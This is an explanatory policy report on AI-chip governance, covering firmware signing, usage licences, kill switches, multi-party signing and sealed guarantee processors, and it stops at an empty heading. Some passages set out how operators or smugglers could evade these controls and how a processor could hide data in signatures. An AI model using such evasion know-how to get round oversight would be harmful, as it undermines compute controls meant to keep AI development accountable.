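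The Huawei case also shows that such work may count for little politically. British officials blamed the faults they found on poor engineering, not the Chinese state. The government still banned purchases of new Huawei equipment for 5G networks in 2020, after American sanctions had disrupted Huawei's supply of chips. A Chinese official who remembered this might doubt that Nvidia's openness would make much difference in China.

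### The power to sign the next update

Even a perfect inspection shows only what the chip was like that day. Nvidia's GPUs run firmware that Nvidia has signed, and they will also run the next version it signs. One update could make a clean chip report its location or shut down on command, with no change to the hardware. The American government could ask Nvidia for that update, or require it by law, after the chip was made.

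The operator of a data-centre GPU can refuse updates, because the chip doesn't fetch them by itself. But some of the GPU's firmware comes with the driver, and new AI software often needs a recent driver. An operator who refused every update would gradually lose the ability to run new programs, and would keep every security flaw that Nvidia had since fixed. An operator who installs an update may not be able to reverse it, because many chips won't load old firmware once they have run a newer version. This is a sensible precaution against attackers reintroducing an old flaw, but it also stops a buyer from undoing an unwelcome update.

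The most useful promise Nvidia could make to a suspicious buyer is that the chip can't run new firmware without the buyer's consent. This is easier to check than a promise that the chip has no backdoor, because it depends on one small part of the chip, the root of trust. A promise that there is no backdoor could also become false after a firmware update.

### Open designs and a second signature

Two projects publish designs for that part. Google and the British non-profit lowRISC started *OpenTitan*, a complete security chip. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched *Caliptra*, a block that chip makers can build into a larger processor. Anyone can read both projects' circuit descriptions and firmware to look for a hidden command.

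A root of trust is tiny compared with a GPU, so examining it under a microscope is far more practical. The published description of an open root of trust still differs from the final layout, which includes the factory's own cell designs, and the factory usually keeps those confidential. An open design is good evidence about who can change the firmware but weak evidence about the rest of the GPU. For example, a shutdown circuit in the memory controller could work without involving the root of trust.

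Caliptra also lets the machine's owner add its own key, and the block then accepts only firmware that both the maker and the owner have signed. If a GPU applied this rule to all its firmware, Nvidia would need the buyer's consent to change it, and the buyer couldn't install doctored firmware to fake a location. The buyer could read each update, rebuild it and watch it run on a few machines before signing.

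Letting operators refuse updates conflicts with enforcement, because they can refuse the ones that make cheating harder. If a researcher found a bug that lets an H200 report a false location, a smuggler would refuse the update that fixes it. The CNAS design would prevent this by blocking chips with outdated firmware, but that would give whoever signs the firmware the power that Beijing says it fears.

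Giving the buyer a time limit of, say, 60 days to examine an update might satisfy both sides reasonably well. If the buyer hadn't installed it by then, the chip would keep running on the old firmware, but the export authority would stop accepting its reports and could send an inspector instead. The attestation shows which version is running, so the authority would see a refusal. However, criminals could exploit a known flaw during those 60 days, and an urgent fix would need a faster procedure that the buyer trusted.

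### Would buyers go elsewhere?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, sees the H20 dispute as an early example of the harm that visible American controls could do. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that foreign customers will turn to suppliers that impose fewer political conditions, even if their chips are no better. It compares AI chips with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worry about American control through its software.

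CSIS doesn't think the direct cost of location checks is the main problem. It estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Lost sales could easily exceed that, since losing 1% of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in quarterly sales to Chinese customers would mean losing $24 million.

The H20 doesn't fit this argument well. No law required it to have a location check, and Nvidia denied that it could be controlled remotely. Beijing objected anyway, citing a bill that hadn't passed, so leaving the controls out did not earn Nvidia much trust. TRT World reported in December 2025 that security specialists thought location checks could be built without compromising the chip or its customers' data, but buyers can't test that opinion.

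It also isn't clear which suppliers buyers would switch to. CSIS suggests that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit, but none of those countries has a rival close to Nvidia's size. Huawei is a more plausible alternative, but the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, which delayed the model (*China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*). The F-35 comparison therefore probably matters more over ten or fifteen years than it does now.

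CSIS accepts a version of the argument, made by the Chip Security Act's sponsors, that controls could lead to more exports. It recommends voluntary checks, with easier access to American chips for companies that agree to them, and an independent technical review by NIST before any mandate. Accepting checks in return for access seems fair for a data centre in Malaysia that would otherwise get no licence.

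The bargain offers much less to a buyer in China. The H200s licensed for ByteDance are allowed to be there, so Washington isn't worried about their location. The bargain has to appeal to buyers in other countries, who would be accepting a check that Nvidia can later change. Nvidia has published the code of its Fleet Intelligence agent but not the GPU's firmware, which a suspicious buyer would most want to read.

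## Usage licences and remote disabling

Some American researchers have proposed openly building chips with a remote shutdown similar to the one Beijing accused Nvidia of hiding in the H20. "Secure, Governable Chips", the CNAS report which proposed governing chips without insecure back doors, and *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, were both published in January 2024. Both described data-centre chips that would stop working unless somebody kept renewing their licence to run.

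CNAS compares its operating licences to the product keys that unlock proprietary software, and says that some commercial hardware already works this way. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of Intel On Demand, where customers must buy a licence to unlock certain chip functions. A blogger, struct (2024), made a less favourable comparison to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films.

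### How a licensed chip would work

RAND's scheme has three parts: a licence, a meter that counts what the chip does, and something that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, turned this into a procedure simple enough to add to existing chips through a firmware update:

1. The operator reads the identity number of each chip and sends the numbers to a licence office. Email would do.
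2. If the office approves, it makes a small file for each chip, containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance. The office signs the file with its private key.
3. The operator loads the file onto the chip. The chip checks the signature against the office's public key, checks that the identity number is its own, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
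4. The chip records the licence number in memory that the operator can't rewrite, and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip looks for another licence, and if it finds none, it refuses to compute until it gets one.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ *clock cycles*, the basic time steps of a chip's operation. An H100 runs at about 1.7 billion cycles per second, so the licence would last roughly a week.

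The checks in step 3 stop an operator from forging a licence, using one licence on a thousand chips, or loading the same one every week. The memory in step 4 is harder to provide. Petrie suggests using fuses that a chip can burn but never restore, and guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, weekly renewals for five years need 260 fuses and monthly ones need 60. In his simplest version, switching the chip off discards the rest of the current licence, so every restart uses another fuse.

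O'Gara and colleagues list things a meter could measure instead of clock cycles, including energy, arithmetic operations, transfers to memory and traffic between chips. Petrie prefers clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and he only wants to turn chips on or off. A regulator interested in large training runs would learn more from operations or traffic. Using several meters would make tampering harder, because the chip could check whether their readings agree. Petrie notes that a mismatch would have to carry a penalty for the owner, such as losing the rest of the allowance. An honest operator with a faulty meter would face the same penalty.

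### What the renewal dates reveal

A location check sends information out of the machine, whereas a licence is a file sent to it. The file contains nothing about the user's work, and the chip doesn't need an internet connection, so a laboratory that keeps its machines offline can bring in its licences on a memory stick. The office learns which chips the operator has, which an export authority probably knows already. It doesn't need to see any prompts or programs, although Petrie says it could also ask for the chip's location and purpose in the licence application.

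But the office also learns when the operator asks for more. Suppose that the meter counts operations and each licence covers 10²¹ of them. A chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second uses up its licence in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At half that rate it takes 58 days. In general,

average operations per second = operations in the licence / seconds between renewals

If each licence covers the same amount of work and the operator renews when it runs out, renewals on 1 March, 30 March and 27 May show the office that the chip did half as much work per day after 30 March as before it. The same change in 1,000 chips at one site would probably mean that a large training run had ended.

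This leaks less than Nvidia's telemetry, because the office gets only an average over several weeks. Smaller licences leak more. A licence for 10¹⁹ operations lasts about seven hours at full speed, so its renewals would show whether the chip was busier by day than at night. Smaller licences also let the office stop a chip sooner, so a regulator who wants tighter control will learn more about the operator's business, even unintentionally.

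An operator could hide its pattern of use by requesting the same number of licences every month and saving the spare ones. Petrie treats this as a way to cheat, since an owner with a year's supply could ignore a refusal to issue more. He suggests that, before issuing new licences, regulators could demand an attestation from the chip that it has used its old ones. That would protect the regulator's control, but the chip would then be reporting on its own use.

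A licence that expires on a fixed date, such as 1 July, doesn't reveal how much a chip was used, because busy and idle chips renew on the same day. It requires a clock that the chip's operator can't stop or set back. The bigger limitation is that it can't measure how much computing a chip does. Petrie's method of counting clock cycles falls between a fixed-date licence and one that meters computing. The clock keeps running while a chip waits for work, but GPUs slow it down to save power, so renewal dates would still reveal something about how busy the chip was.

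A licence that lasts a fixed period seems good enough for catching smugglers, because the authority only has to decide whether this operator should have this chip. Counting operations would matter more for a rule like the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which equals 10,000 of the licences in the example. But the count wouldn't show whether a developer who used 10,000 licences had trained one huge model or run thousands of small jobs.

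### Limiting the size of a cluster

RAND's other idea was to limit how many chips can work together. The chip in the example would need nearly 800 years to do 10²⁵ operations on its own. Ten thousand of them could do it in 29 days, but they would have to exchange results constantly over fast links. Without those links, having many chips isn't much use for training a large model.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the traffic between chips. Each chip could then keep a list of the chips whose keys it accepts and refuse fast connections to any others. If groups were limited to 256 chips, one group would need about three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. The limit would not affect a hospital renting eight GPUs, whereas a licence would affect it at every renewal.

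A cluster limit also needs no licence office. It doesn't reveal how busy a chip is, and nobody can stop a chip by refusing to sign a licence. The encryption would also give operators some benefit by protecting model weights from a thief who tapped the cables.

However, when a chip fails, its replacement has to join the group, so somebody must be able to change the list, and whoever can do that has some control over the hardware. Researchers are also learning to train models across slower connections, and Ansari lists such distributed training among the main threats to rules based on computing power. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so smugglers could still sell their GPUs for that use. A cluster limit therefore seems better suited to rules about training, and a licence to rules about who may have the chips.

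### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In an August 2025 post that also cited the Clipper chip, Nvidia argued that a kill switch would create a single point of failure and help hackers, and that building one into the hardware would leave a permanent flaw that the user couldn't control. Nvidia compared this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It rejected the comparison with phones that can be wiped remotely, because that feature is optional and the owner controls it. It also listed machines that contain its chips, including MRI scanners and air-traffic radar.

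The list is a little unfair, because CNAS wants these mechanisms mainly on data-centre chips. But hospitals that rent GPUs also depend on data-centre chips, as may a country's banks and telephone companies. In a trade dispute, the US government could stop answering renewal requests instead of sending a shutdown command. With licences like those in the example, the busiest chips would then stop within a month.

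Licences could lapse even without a dispute. In the autumn of 2025, a budget fight in Congress closed much of the US government for 43 days. If a licence office had closed with it, every 29-day licence would have expired before the staff came back.

Nvidia's point about hackers applies less to licences than to kill switches. Someone who stole the key to a kill switch could stop every chip, whereas someone who stole a licence-signing key could license every smuggled chip. That would be a disaster for the export authority but wouldn't hurt the hospital. To stop the hospital's work, an attacker would have to block new licences until the old ones ran out, and the hospital would have some warning.

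Petrie's numbering rule seems to leave a gap. The thief could sign a licence with the highest possible number and a tiny allowance. Once a chip had used it, the chip would refuse every genuine licence because none would have a high enough number. If the operator's software loaded licences automatically, one bad batch could permanently disable a data centre. A chip that accepted only the next number in the sequence would avoid this.

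### Longer licences, slower chips and appeals

Longer licences are one way to make refusal less dangerous. Petrie says the regulator can issue enough licences to spare operators trouble while keeping the ability to halt chips in an emergency, but it can't spare them much trouble and also keep much of that ability. A year-long licence gives a hospital time to challenge a refusal or find other hardware. It also gives a thief up to a year of free computing and would be no help in an emergency.

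A licence system could also slow an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it. At a tenth of its normal speed, the hospital's GPU would still produce summaries, but they would arrive late. A smuggler with 10,000 chips would still have the equivalent of 1,000. O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip could also restrict one function and leave the others alone. Slowing only the links between chips looks like the best version of this, because it would make large training runs impractical but let a model on a single GPU run as usual. It would be too weak for an office that wanted to stop smuggled chips from running finished models.

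Notice and appeal depend more on law than on hardware. CSIS read the draft Chip Security Act as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process, but the June 2026 wording contains no such assurance. A licensing law could require 60 days' written notice and a hearing, but a right to appeal is worth little if the hardware stops the chip before the hearing. A foreign operator might also doubt that an American court would side with it against the American government.

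### Three signatures out of five

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that researchers design systems in which several parties issue licences together. Petrie proposes that several regulators, or a set fraction of them such as two-thirds, sign each licence. Cryptographers call this *k-of-n* signing, where the chip requires signatures from *k* of *n* possible signers. Clipper's escrow was similar to a 2-of-2 scheme, since the police needed a component from each agency.

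Suppose that five offices each have a private key, that every chip stores all five public keys, and that a chip accepts a licence with at least three valid signatures. In this 3-of-5 scheme, one office can't license a smuggler's chips by itself, and a thief has to steal three keys to forge a licence. Stopping a chip takes three refusals, because if only two offices refuse to sign, the other three can still renew its licence. In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, forging a licence takes *k* keys, and stopping a chip takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals.

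The last column of the table assumes that each office has a 5% chance of being closed when a licence falls due, independently of the others.

| Signatures required, out of 5 | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that stop a chip | Chance that too few offices are open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 23% |

Raising *k*, the number of signatures a licence requires, makes the power to grant licences harder to abuse, but it also makes deadlock more likely and the power to refuse licences easier to abuse. A hospital that fears losing its GPUs is therefore safer with a lower *k*, although people tend to assume that more signatures mean more protection. For a command that disables a chip or a change to its firmware, each extra signature required does protect the user.

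The arithmetic also depends on the offices deciding independently, and governments often don't. CNAS names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as especially important for Washington to coordinate with. If those four and the United States held the five keys, Washington would need to persuade only two of the others to join it in refusing to sign. An operator in Malaysia would have no office from its own government among the five, and giving Malaysia one of the keys would help only if two other governments were willing to sign.

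If the chip keeps the public keys in memory that nobody can modify, nobody can cancel a stolen key. Petrie puts the keys in the firmware, so the manufacturer can replace a stolen key with an update. But unless firmware updates also need several signatures, the manufacturer could get around the 3-of-5 rule by replacing all five keys with one of its own, and a government could order it to do so.

### How close licences are

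In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept for usage licences would take three months and a more robust version six months, and that chips could be using licences within a year. He was optimistic because, according to Nvidia's documents, the H100 already checks its firmware and refuses old versions. He also thought licensing would probably be simpler to build than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put on some gaming cards in 2021, because a licence doesn't have to recognise what the chip is doing.

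The mining limit isn't an encouraging precedent. Within weeks of introducing it, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed it from one model of card. A similar mistake in licence firmware could be permanent for some chips. Petrie warns that if one signed release has a flaw, any chip that hasn't been updated past that release can keep running it indefinitely.

In April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip metering as needing research and cited an assessment that no working prototype existed. Location checks are further along. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that prototypes already work on H100s. Metering is difficult mainly because the person holding the chip may want to break the meter. A later design of Petrie's, which Ansari describes, would scatter 10,000 small circuits across the chip. Each would check licences and control a piece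 of essential logic, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up about half a per cent of an H100. However, they would be exposed across the chip's whole surface, with no sealed enclosure around them. Other designs put the meter on a separate, sealed processor with programmable rules.

CNAS expects the new chips to take years to develop, and Ansari reports that they would then need about four more years to become widespread. Firmware could reach existing chips sooner, but only if their owners installed it. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in the owner's next chip purchase. Neither incentive would matter to a smuggler who already has the hardware, so licences would mostly affect chips not yet sold.

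In 2025, Foster was planning to keep unlicensed chips from starting up, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* described as technically much harder than tracking them. The Chip Security Act left out this requirement. Infobae points out that the Act would help officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Foster now plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and would have to verify that licence before connecting.

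The bill's effect depends on what "connect" means. If it means joining a network, a smuggler could avoid the check by keeping the chip offline. If it means starting up, the bill would require something close to Petrie's design. The reports also don't mention who would sign the licences, how long they would last, or whether an unlicensed chip would stop or only slow down.

Foster told MIT Technology Review that a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia under criminal investigation for suspected smuggling, had won him more support among his colleagues. The Chip Security Act will probably become law before his colleagues see his new bill, but the act's first location rules could take another year. Congress may therefore be debating licences before location checks are required for any exported chip.

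## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees and workload checks

A licence office can stop a chip without learning much about what the chip has done, but enforcing a rule about the size of training runs requires that knowledge. The obvious source is the developer's logs, which contain most of what the developer wants to keep secret. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, would instead use a small processor beside each AI chip to examine the work and report only a conclusion.

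The idea came from David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of it. Petrie also designed the firmware licences that count clock cycles. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) revised the plan eight months later and dropped some of the original promises about privacy.

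### A second processor in a sealed box

All data and instructions going in or out of the AI chip pass through the small processor, called the *guarantee processor*, which can also read some of what is inside the chip. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. If somebody tries to open it, sensors erase the secret keys, so the processor can no longer sign anything. The designers could also have the sensors destroy the chip. They would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it with a message.

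*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how to build such a box. One kind of sensor is a fine conducting mesh in the walls, whose electrical resistance changes if a drill breaks it. A battery keeps the sensor working when the power is off. The suggested ways to destroy a chip range from excess voltage to nanothermite, a material that would burn out the circuits.

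GPUs are hard to seal because they run hot, with a Blackwell B200 giving off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and because large clusters need constant repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. A box that erases its keys whenever a technician opens it would make each repair expensive. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips inside the box, or settling for seals and cameras that show tampering afterwards.

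Changing only firmware or software would be quickest, but would rely on the limited hardware security that machines already have. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, the most promising of the parts that outsiders could modify. Amazon already uses cards of its own design as a security boundary. The modified card would encrypt what it sends. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic to the wider network would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of the chip's capacity, and encrypting the much faster links between GPUs about 3%.

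The guarantee processor would have a published design, as OpenTitan and Caliptra do, and buyers could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers and having them vote, although one bad processor might then be able to disrupt the chip's work.

### From chip records to one answer

Suppose a developer wants to prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10,000 operations. (A real limit would be more like 10²⁵, and thousands of chips would share the work, but two chips are enough to show the method.)

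1. The operator switches chips A and B off and on again to clear their memory. Each guarantee processor picks a new session number and sets its counter to zero.
2. A does 2,000 operations, which its processor counts using the GPU's own counters, the instructions sent to it, or its power use.
3. A sends its result to B. A's processor attaches a log that reads "A: 2,000".
4. B does 1,000 operations on that result and sends it back with the log "A: 2,000, B: 1,000".
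5. A's processor copies the line about B into its own log. Where two logs disagree about a chip, it keeps the higher figure.
6. When training ends, the processor adds up the lines, gets 3,000, and compares this with the limit.
7. It signs a statement that the model with this hash took fewer than 10,000 operations.

Giving each chip its own line in the log prevents double counting. If each chip passed on only a running total, B would return 3,000, A would add its own 2,000 again, and the total would be 5,000. A log with a line for each of a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips normally exchange.

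The verifier receives the signed statement, with its own nonce and the firmware version. It doesn't receive the log, so it can't see the true total, the number of chips or how they shared the work.

Step 2 is the easiest to attack, because the count may come from the GPU, which outsiders can't audit. The guarantee processor could therefore redo a random sample of the GPU's calculations and compare the results.

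A developer could also hide earlier training by bringing in a half-trained model disguised as data. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor record a hash of everything that enters the cluster. An auditor could then confirm that the files were ordinary data, but would have to see at least a sample of them. Alternatively, the processor could accept only files whose hashes an auditor had recorded months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, a developer training in stages would need over two years to reach 10²⁷. This option would reveal less to the auditor, but it would inconvenience honest developers who want to train on recent data.

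The signed statement covers one model and doesn't show that the developer trained no others. To show that, the processors would have to account for all the computing their chips could have done, including idle time, which they could certify. If a data centre can do 10²⁶ operations in a month and its records account for only 6 × 10²⁵, the other 4 × 10²⁵ could include a training run four times the EU's threshold. Somebody would still need a list of all the chips, because computing done on an unlisted chip wouldn't appear as a gap in the records.

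Even with a complete account, a developer could get around the limit by training several smaller models, each under the limit, and sending each question to whichever model handles it best. Petrie and colleagues expect this to work less well than one large model, so a regulator could allow for it by setting the limit lower.

### Recognising the type of work

A rule might forbid certain training methods rather than large amounts of computation. The guarantee processor could infer the likely method from patterns of activity, as an observer can with telemetry, but it would have far more data. Petrie and Aarne suggest running a language model inside the secure hardware to analyze the logs. After a false alarm, an honest developer would have to reveal its methods or remain under suspicion. Such a classifier is also harder to fool when developers don't know how it works, but keeping it secret conflicts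 with the openness that is meant to earn the system trust.

The two authors prefer to have software declare each operation as it happens, such as "multiply these two blocks of memory". The processor would check a sample of the declarations and use them to reconstruct how the model was produced. They estimate that developing a language for these declarations and a way to check them would take about 20 person-years. The volume of data is a problem, because 100,000 chips could produce a gigabyte of declarations every second.

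Even the most detailed workload check would not reveal how someone intends to use a result. A program that searches for security holes does the same computing whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

### What an answer gives away

The guarantee processor needs access to the information it is supposed to keep private. Clipper's escrow agents held keys that could decrypt conversations, whereas the prompts, training data and model weights would themselves pass through this processor. Privacy therefore depends on what the processor is allowed to send out.

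Petrie and colleagues promised in 2024 that the design would never involve "phoning home" without the owner's permission and review. Dalrymple originally hoped that chips would enforce rules by themselves, so that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. The 2025 report judged this infeasible for early versions because nobody would trust new hardware without inspecting it, and inspectors need a list of owners and addresses. The report also accepted that a government might compel owners to send answers.

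A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information on average, which seems harmless. But suppose a verifier knows that a developer's total is below 1.024 × 10²⁶ operations and may choose its own thresholds. It asks whether the total is below half of that, and then uses each answer to pick the middle of the range that remains. Every answer halves the range, so ten answers leave

1 / 2¹⁰ = 1 / 1,024

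of it. The verifier now knows the total to within 10²³ operations, which is nearly as good as reading the log.

The verifier learns much less if it has to fix all ten thresholds in advance. A total below the third threshold is also below the fourth, so the ten answers can only show which of eleven intervals contains the total. The verifier therefore learns at most log₂ 11 bits (about 3.5) instead of ten.

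Asking the same question repeatedly also leaks information. If the processor reports every month whether a running total has passed 10²⁵, the verifier learns the month in which it did. Reporting every minute would narrow this to the minute.

A less obvious risk is that tests of a finished model can reveal its design. The 2024 report describes an arrangement in which an evaluator supplies a secret test, the developer supplies a secret model, and the only output is a pass or fail. Keeping the test secret stops the developer from training the model to pass it. But a dishonest evaluator could write a test that passes only models with more than 100 layers, and a few dozen such tests could reveal most of a model's architecture. Someone the developer trusts would therefore have to read each test before it is run.

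The answer itself is only part of what a message can convey. A processor free to reply at any second within an hour could use the timing to send almost 12 more bits. Declining to answer is a third possible answer. These leaks suggest four limits:

- The firmware contains a published list of questions, the same for everyone, and the processor answers no others.
- It answers once for each model, or on fixed dates.
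- Every message has the same length and leaves at a scheduled time, whatever the answer.
- The message goes first to the operator, who can read it and decide whether to forward it.

When a tenant owns the model, the tenant rather than the operator should read the message. An operator or tenant who withholds it will presumably have to explain why, but will at least know what the verifier would have learned.

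A limit on message size protects large secrets better than small ones. At 1,000 bytes a week, a processor would need a billion weeks to leak a trillion-byte model. But the key that decrypts a stored copy of that model may be only 32 bytes long and would fit in the first message.

### Data hidden in a signature

The operator therefore needs to account for every byte. It can't do this if the processor encrypts its message, because a well-encrypted "yes" looks as random as a well-encrypted stolen key. The operator should receive the message in readable form and encrypt it afterwards if it needs to be confidential on the way. Alternatively, the processor could encrypt the message and give the operator the random numbers it used. The operator could then repeat the encryption and check that the results match.

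Signatures are harder to control. In the Schnorr method used for anonymous attestation, the signer picks a random *r*, and the signature includes *s* = *r* − *cx*, where *x* is the private key and anyone can calculate *c*. A malicious processor could use an encrypted 32-byte secret as its *r*, and the signature would still pass every check. Anyone who had kept a copy of *x*, such as a dishonest manufacturer, could then calculate *r* = *s* + *cx* and decrypt the secret. The processor could also send a few bits to an accomplice without *x* by trying one *r* after another until the signature started with those bits.

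One remedy is a type of signature that has only one valid value for each message and key, so a signature that passes the check can't contain extra information. Choosing *r* by a fixed formula isn't enough, because the operator would need the private key to check that the processor had followed it.

The operator could instead help choose the random number. The processor picks *r* and sends *g*^*r*. The operator replies with a random *k*, and the processor must sign with *r* + *k*. The operator can check this, because it can calculate *g*^(*r*+*k*) as *g*^*r* · *g*^*k*. An accomplice who worked out *r* + *k* would learn nothing about *r* without knowing *k*. The processor could still leak a little information by faking failures to avoid certain results, so the operator should treat repeated failures as suspicious.

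With a unique signature, the operator could predict the whole message byte for byte, so the message couldn't carry any other information. The operator has seen the verifier's nonce arrive, can find the threshold on the published list, can calculate the model's hash itself, and knows the true answer. However, Petrie and Aarne want signatures that quantum computers can't forge, and the current standards for those generally allow many valid signatures for one message.

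This method can't cover the encrypted traffic between chips, which is far too large to inspect. The operator would have to keep the cables carrying that traffic inside the building and let only the small messages leave.

### Proving it with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for a processor that has access to everything. The developer would produce the proof on its own machines, and the verifier wouldn't have to trust those machines. The obstacle is still the amount of computation required. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls proofs of training "substantially harder" than proofs of inference, because training takes much longer and each step depends on the one before.

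*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is small by current standards. Proofs for *fine-tuning*, which adjusts an already trained model, are faster. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds per step with 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) for a method that adjusts only a small number of parameters. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours. Combining the 10,000 proofs into a single certificate took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs.

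In the scheme by Liang and colleagues, the developer proves how well a finished model performs, not how it was trained. The developer first commits to the model by publishing something like a hash of it. The auditor picks the test questions only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves how well the committed model does on the questions. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text, the proof took 131 seconds for the operations that the prototype covers, and checking it took less than half a second. But the proof doesn't show how many operations went into training, and the auditor has to know the model's architecture, which many companies keep secret.

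Their figures also suggest that proofs of large training runs are far off. Training that model on a trillion tokens would take about 8 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. At 131 seconds for every 512 tokens, proving only the forward half of each step would take one machine about 8,000 years. Many machines could share the work, and better methods will probably reduce it, but it would have to shrink by a very large factor for such proofs to be practical.

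### Re-running a sample

A verifier can also repeat part of the training and see whether it gets the same result. In the scheme by Yonadav Shavit that Ansari describes, firmware saves copies of the model's weights during training and records their hashes. The developer later hands over the copies, the code and the data. Inspectors pick some segments of the training at random and rerun them on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

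Inspectors can re-run a small sample of the training segments, just as a buyer can inspect a small sample of chips for tampering. If the developer has faked 1% of 10,000 segments, re-running 300 will probably catch at least one, using 3% of the computation of the original training. But GPUs round their results slightly differently when they add numbers in a different order, so inspectors have to accept small differences, and a developer could try to keep faked results within that margin.

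Re-running is the most intrusive of these methods because the neutral cluster holds the actual weights and data. Two rival governments might never agree on who should run the cluster. The limits on what a guarantee processor may send out would also apply to the cluster, and it should erase everything after reporting the result.

### Watching the network

Training a large model takes constant communication between chips, so equipment on the network can collect information about the workload without touching a GPU. A simple device copies the light passing through an optical fibre and can't send anything back to the machines. If the traffic is encrypted, network equipment can detect only how much data moves, when, and between which machines. Otherwise, it can also capture the contents, including people's prompts.

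A device in the path of the traffic could also limit its speed. Ansari mentions a proposal to keep communication outside an approved group of chips below one gigabyte a second. Suppose two groups jointly trained a model with 500 billion parameters, exchanging two bytes per parameter. At that speed, each exchange would take about 17 minutes, but ordinary training may need one every few seconds. However, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, using methods that communicate less often.

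Equipment on the network can't monitor what happens inside a server, and a developer could bypass it with a hidden cable, so an inspector would have to look for one. But the equipment works with any manufacturer's chips, and an operator who distrusts it can unplug it. The verifier and the operator could each install their own device and compare the readings.

| Method | Who must be trusted | What they can see | Main weakness |
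|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Whoever designs, makes and updates it | The processor sees everything, and the verifier sees a fixed answer | A government could probably break the enclosure |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whoever checks the mathematics and software | The result, and often the model's architecture | Far too slow for large training runs |
| Re-running a sample | Whoever runs the neutral cluster | The weights, code and data in the sample | Rivals may not agree on a cluster |
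| Network equipment | Its makers, and inspectors who look for hidden cables | The amount, timing and route of encrypted traffic | It misses work inside a server |

Network equipment with access only to encrypted traffic seems the least worrying of the four for a hospital or a small tenant. It also provides the least information, so a regulator who wanted to know the total training compute would need one of the others.

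### How long it would take

In 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million could put guarantee processors into use within two to four years if engineers could easily fit them to existing machines. If manufacturers instead built the processors into new GPUs, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace chips without the feature in leading AI development, counting from when a manufacturer began serious work.

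Ansari was more cautious in April 2026. He considered guarantee processors and proofs of training, like on-chip meters, technically plausible but without working prototypes. He called schemes in which several parties must approve a training run "speculative". He also noted that nobody had published how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic passes through a second processor.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a prototype. The 2024 report describes an effort to build a proof of concept from ordinary components for under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. The proof of concept was never meant to meet the full security requirements, so it can show that the counting works but not that the device would keep out a government's engineers.

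The tamper-resistant enclosure is probably further from ready than the counting. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under the American standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic hardware, and engineers would have to adapt such designs to handle a GPU's heat. Petrie and Aarne think governments could probably break even the best current enclosures. A network card with seals and regular inspections might be good enough for a domestic rule sooner, because a company caught breaking the seals would have a lot to lose. A treaty between rival governments would need much stronger protection. Ansari warns that by the time that protection is ready, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in so few firms.

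### Who writes the rules

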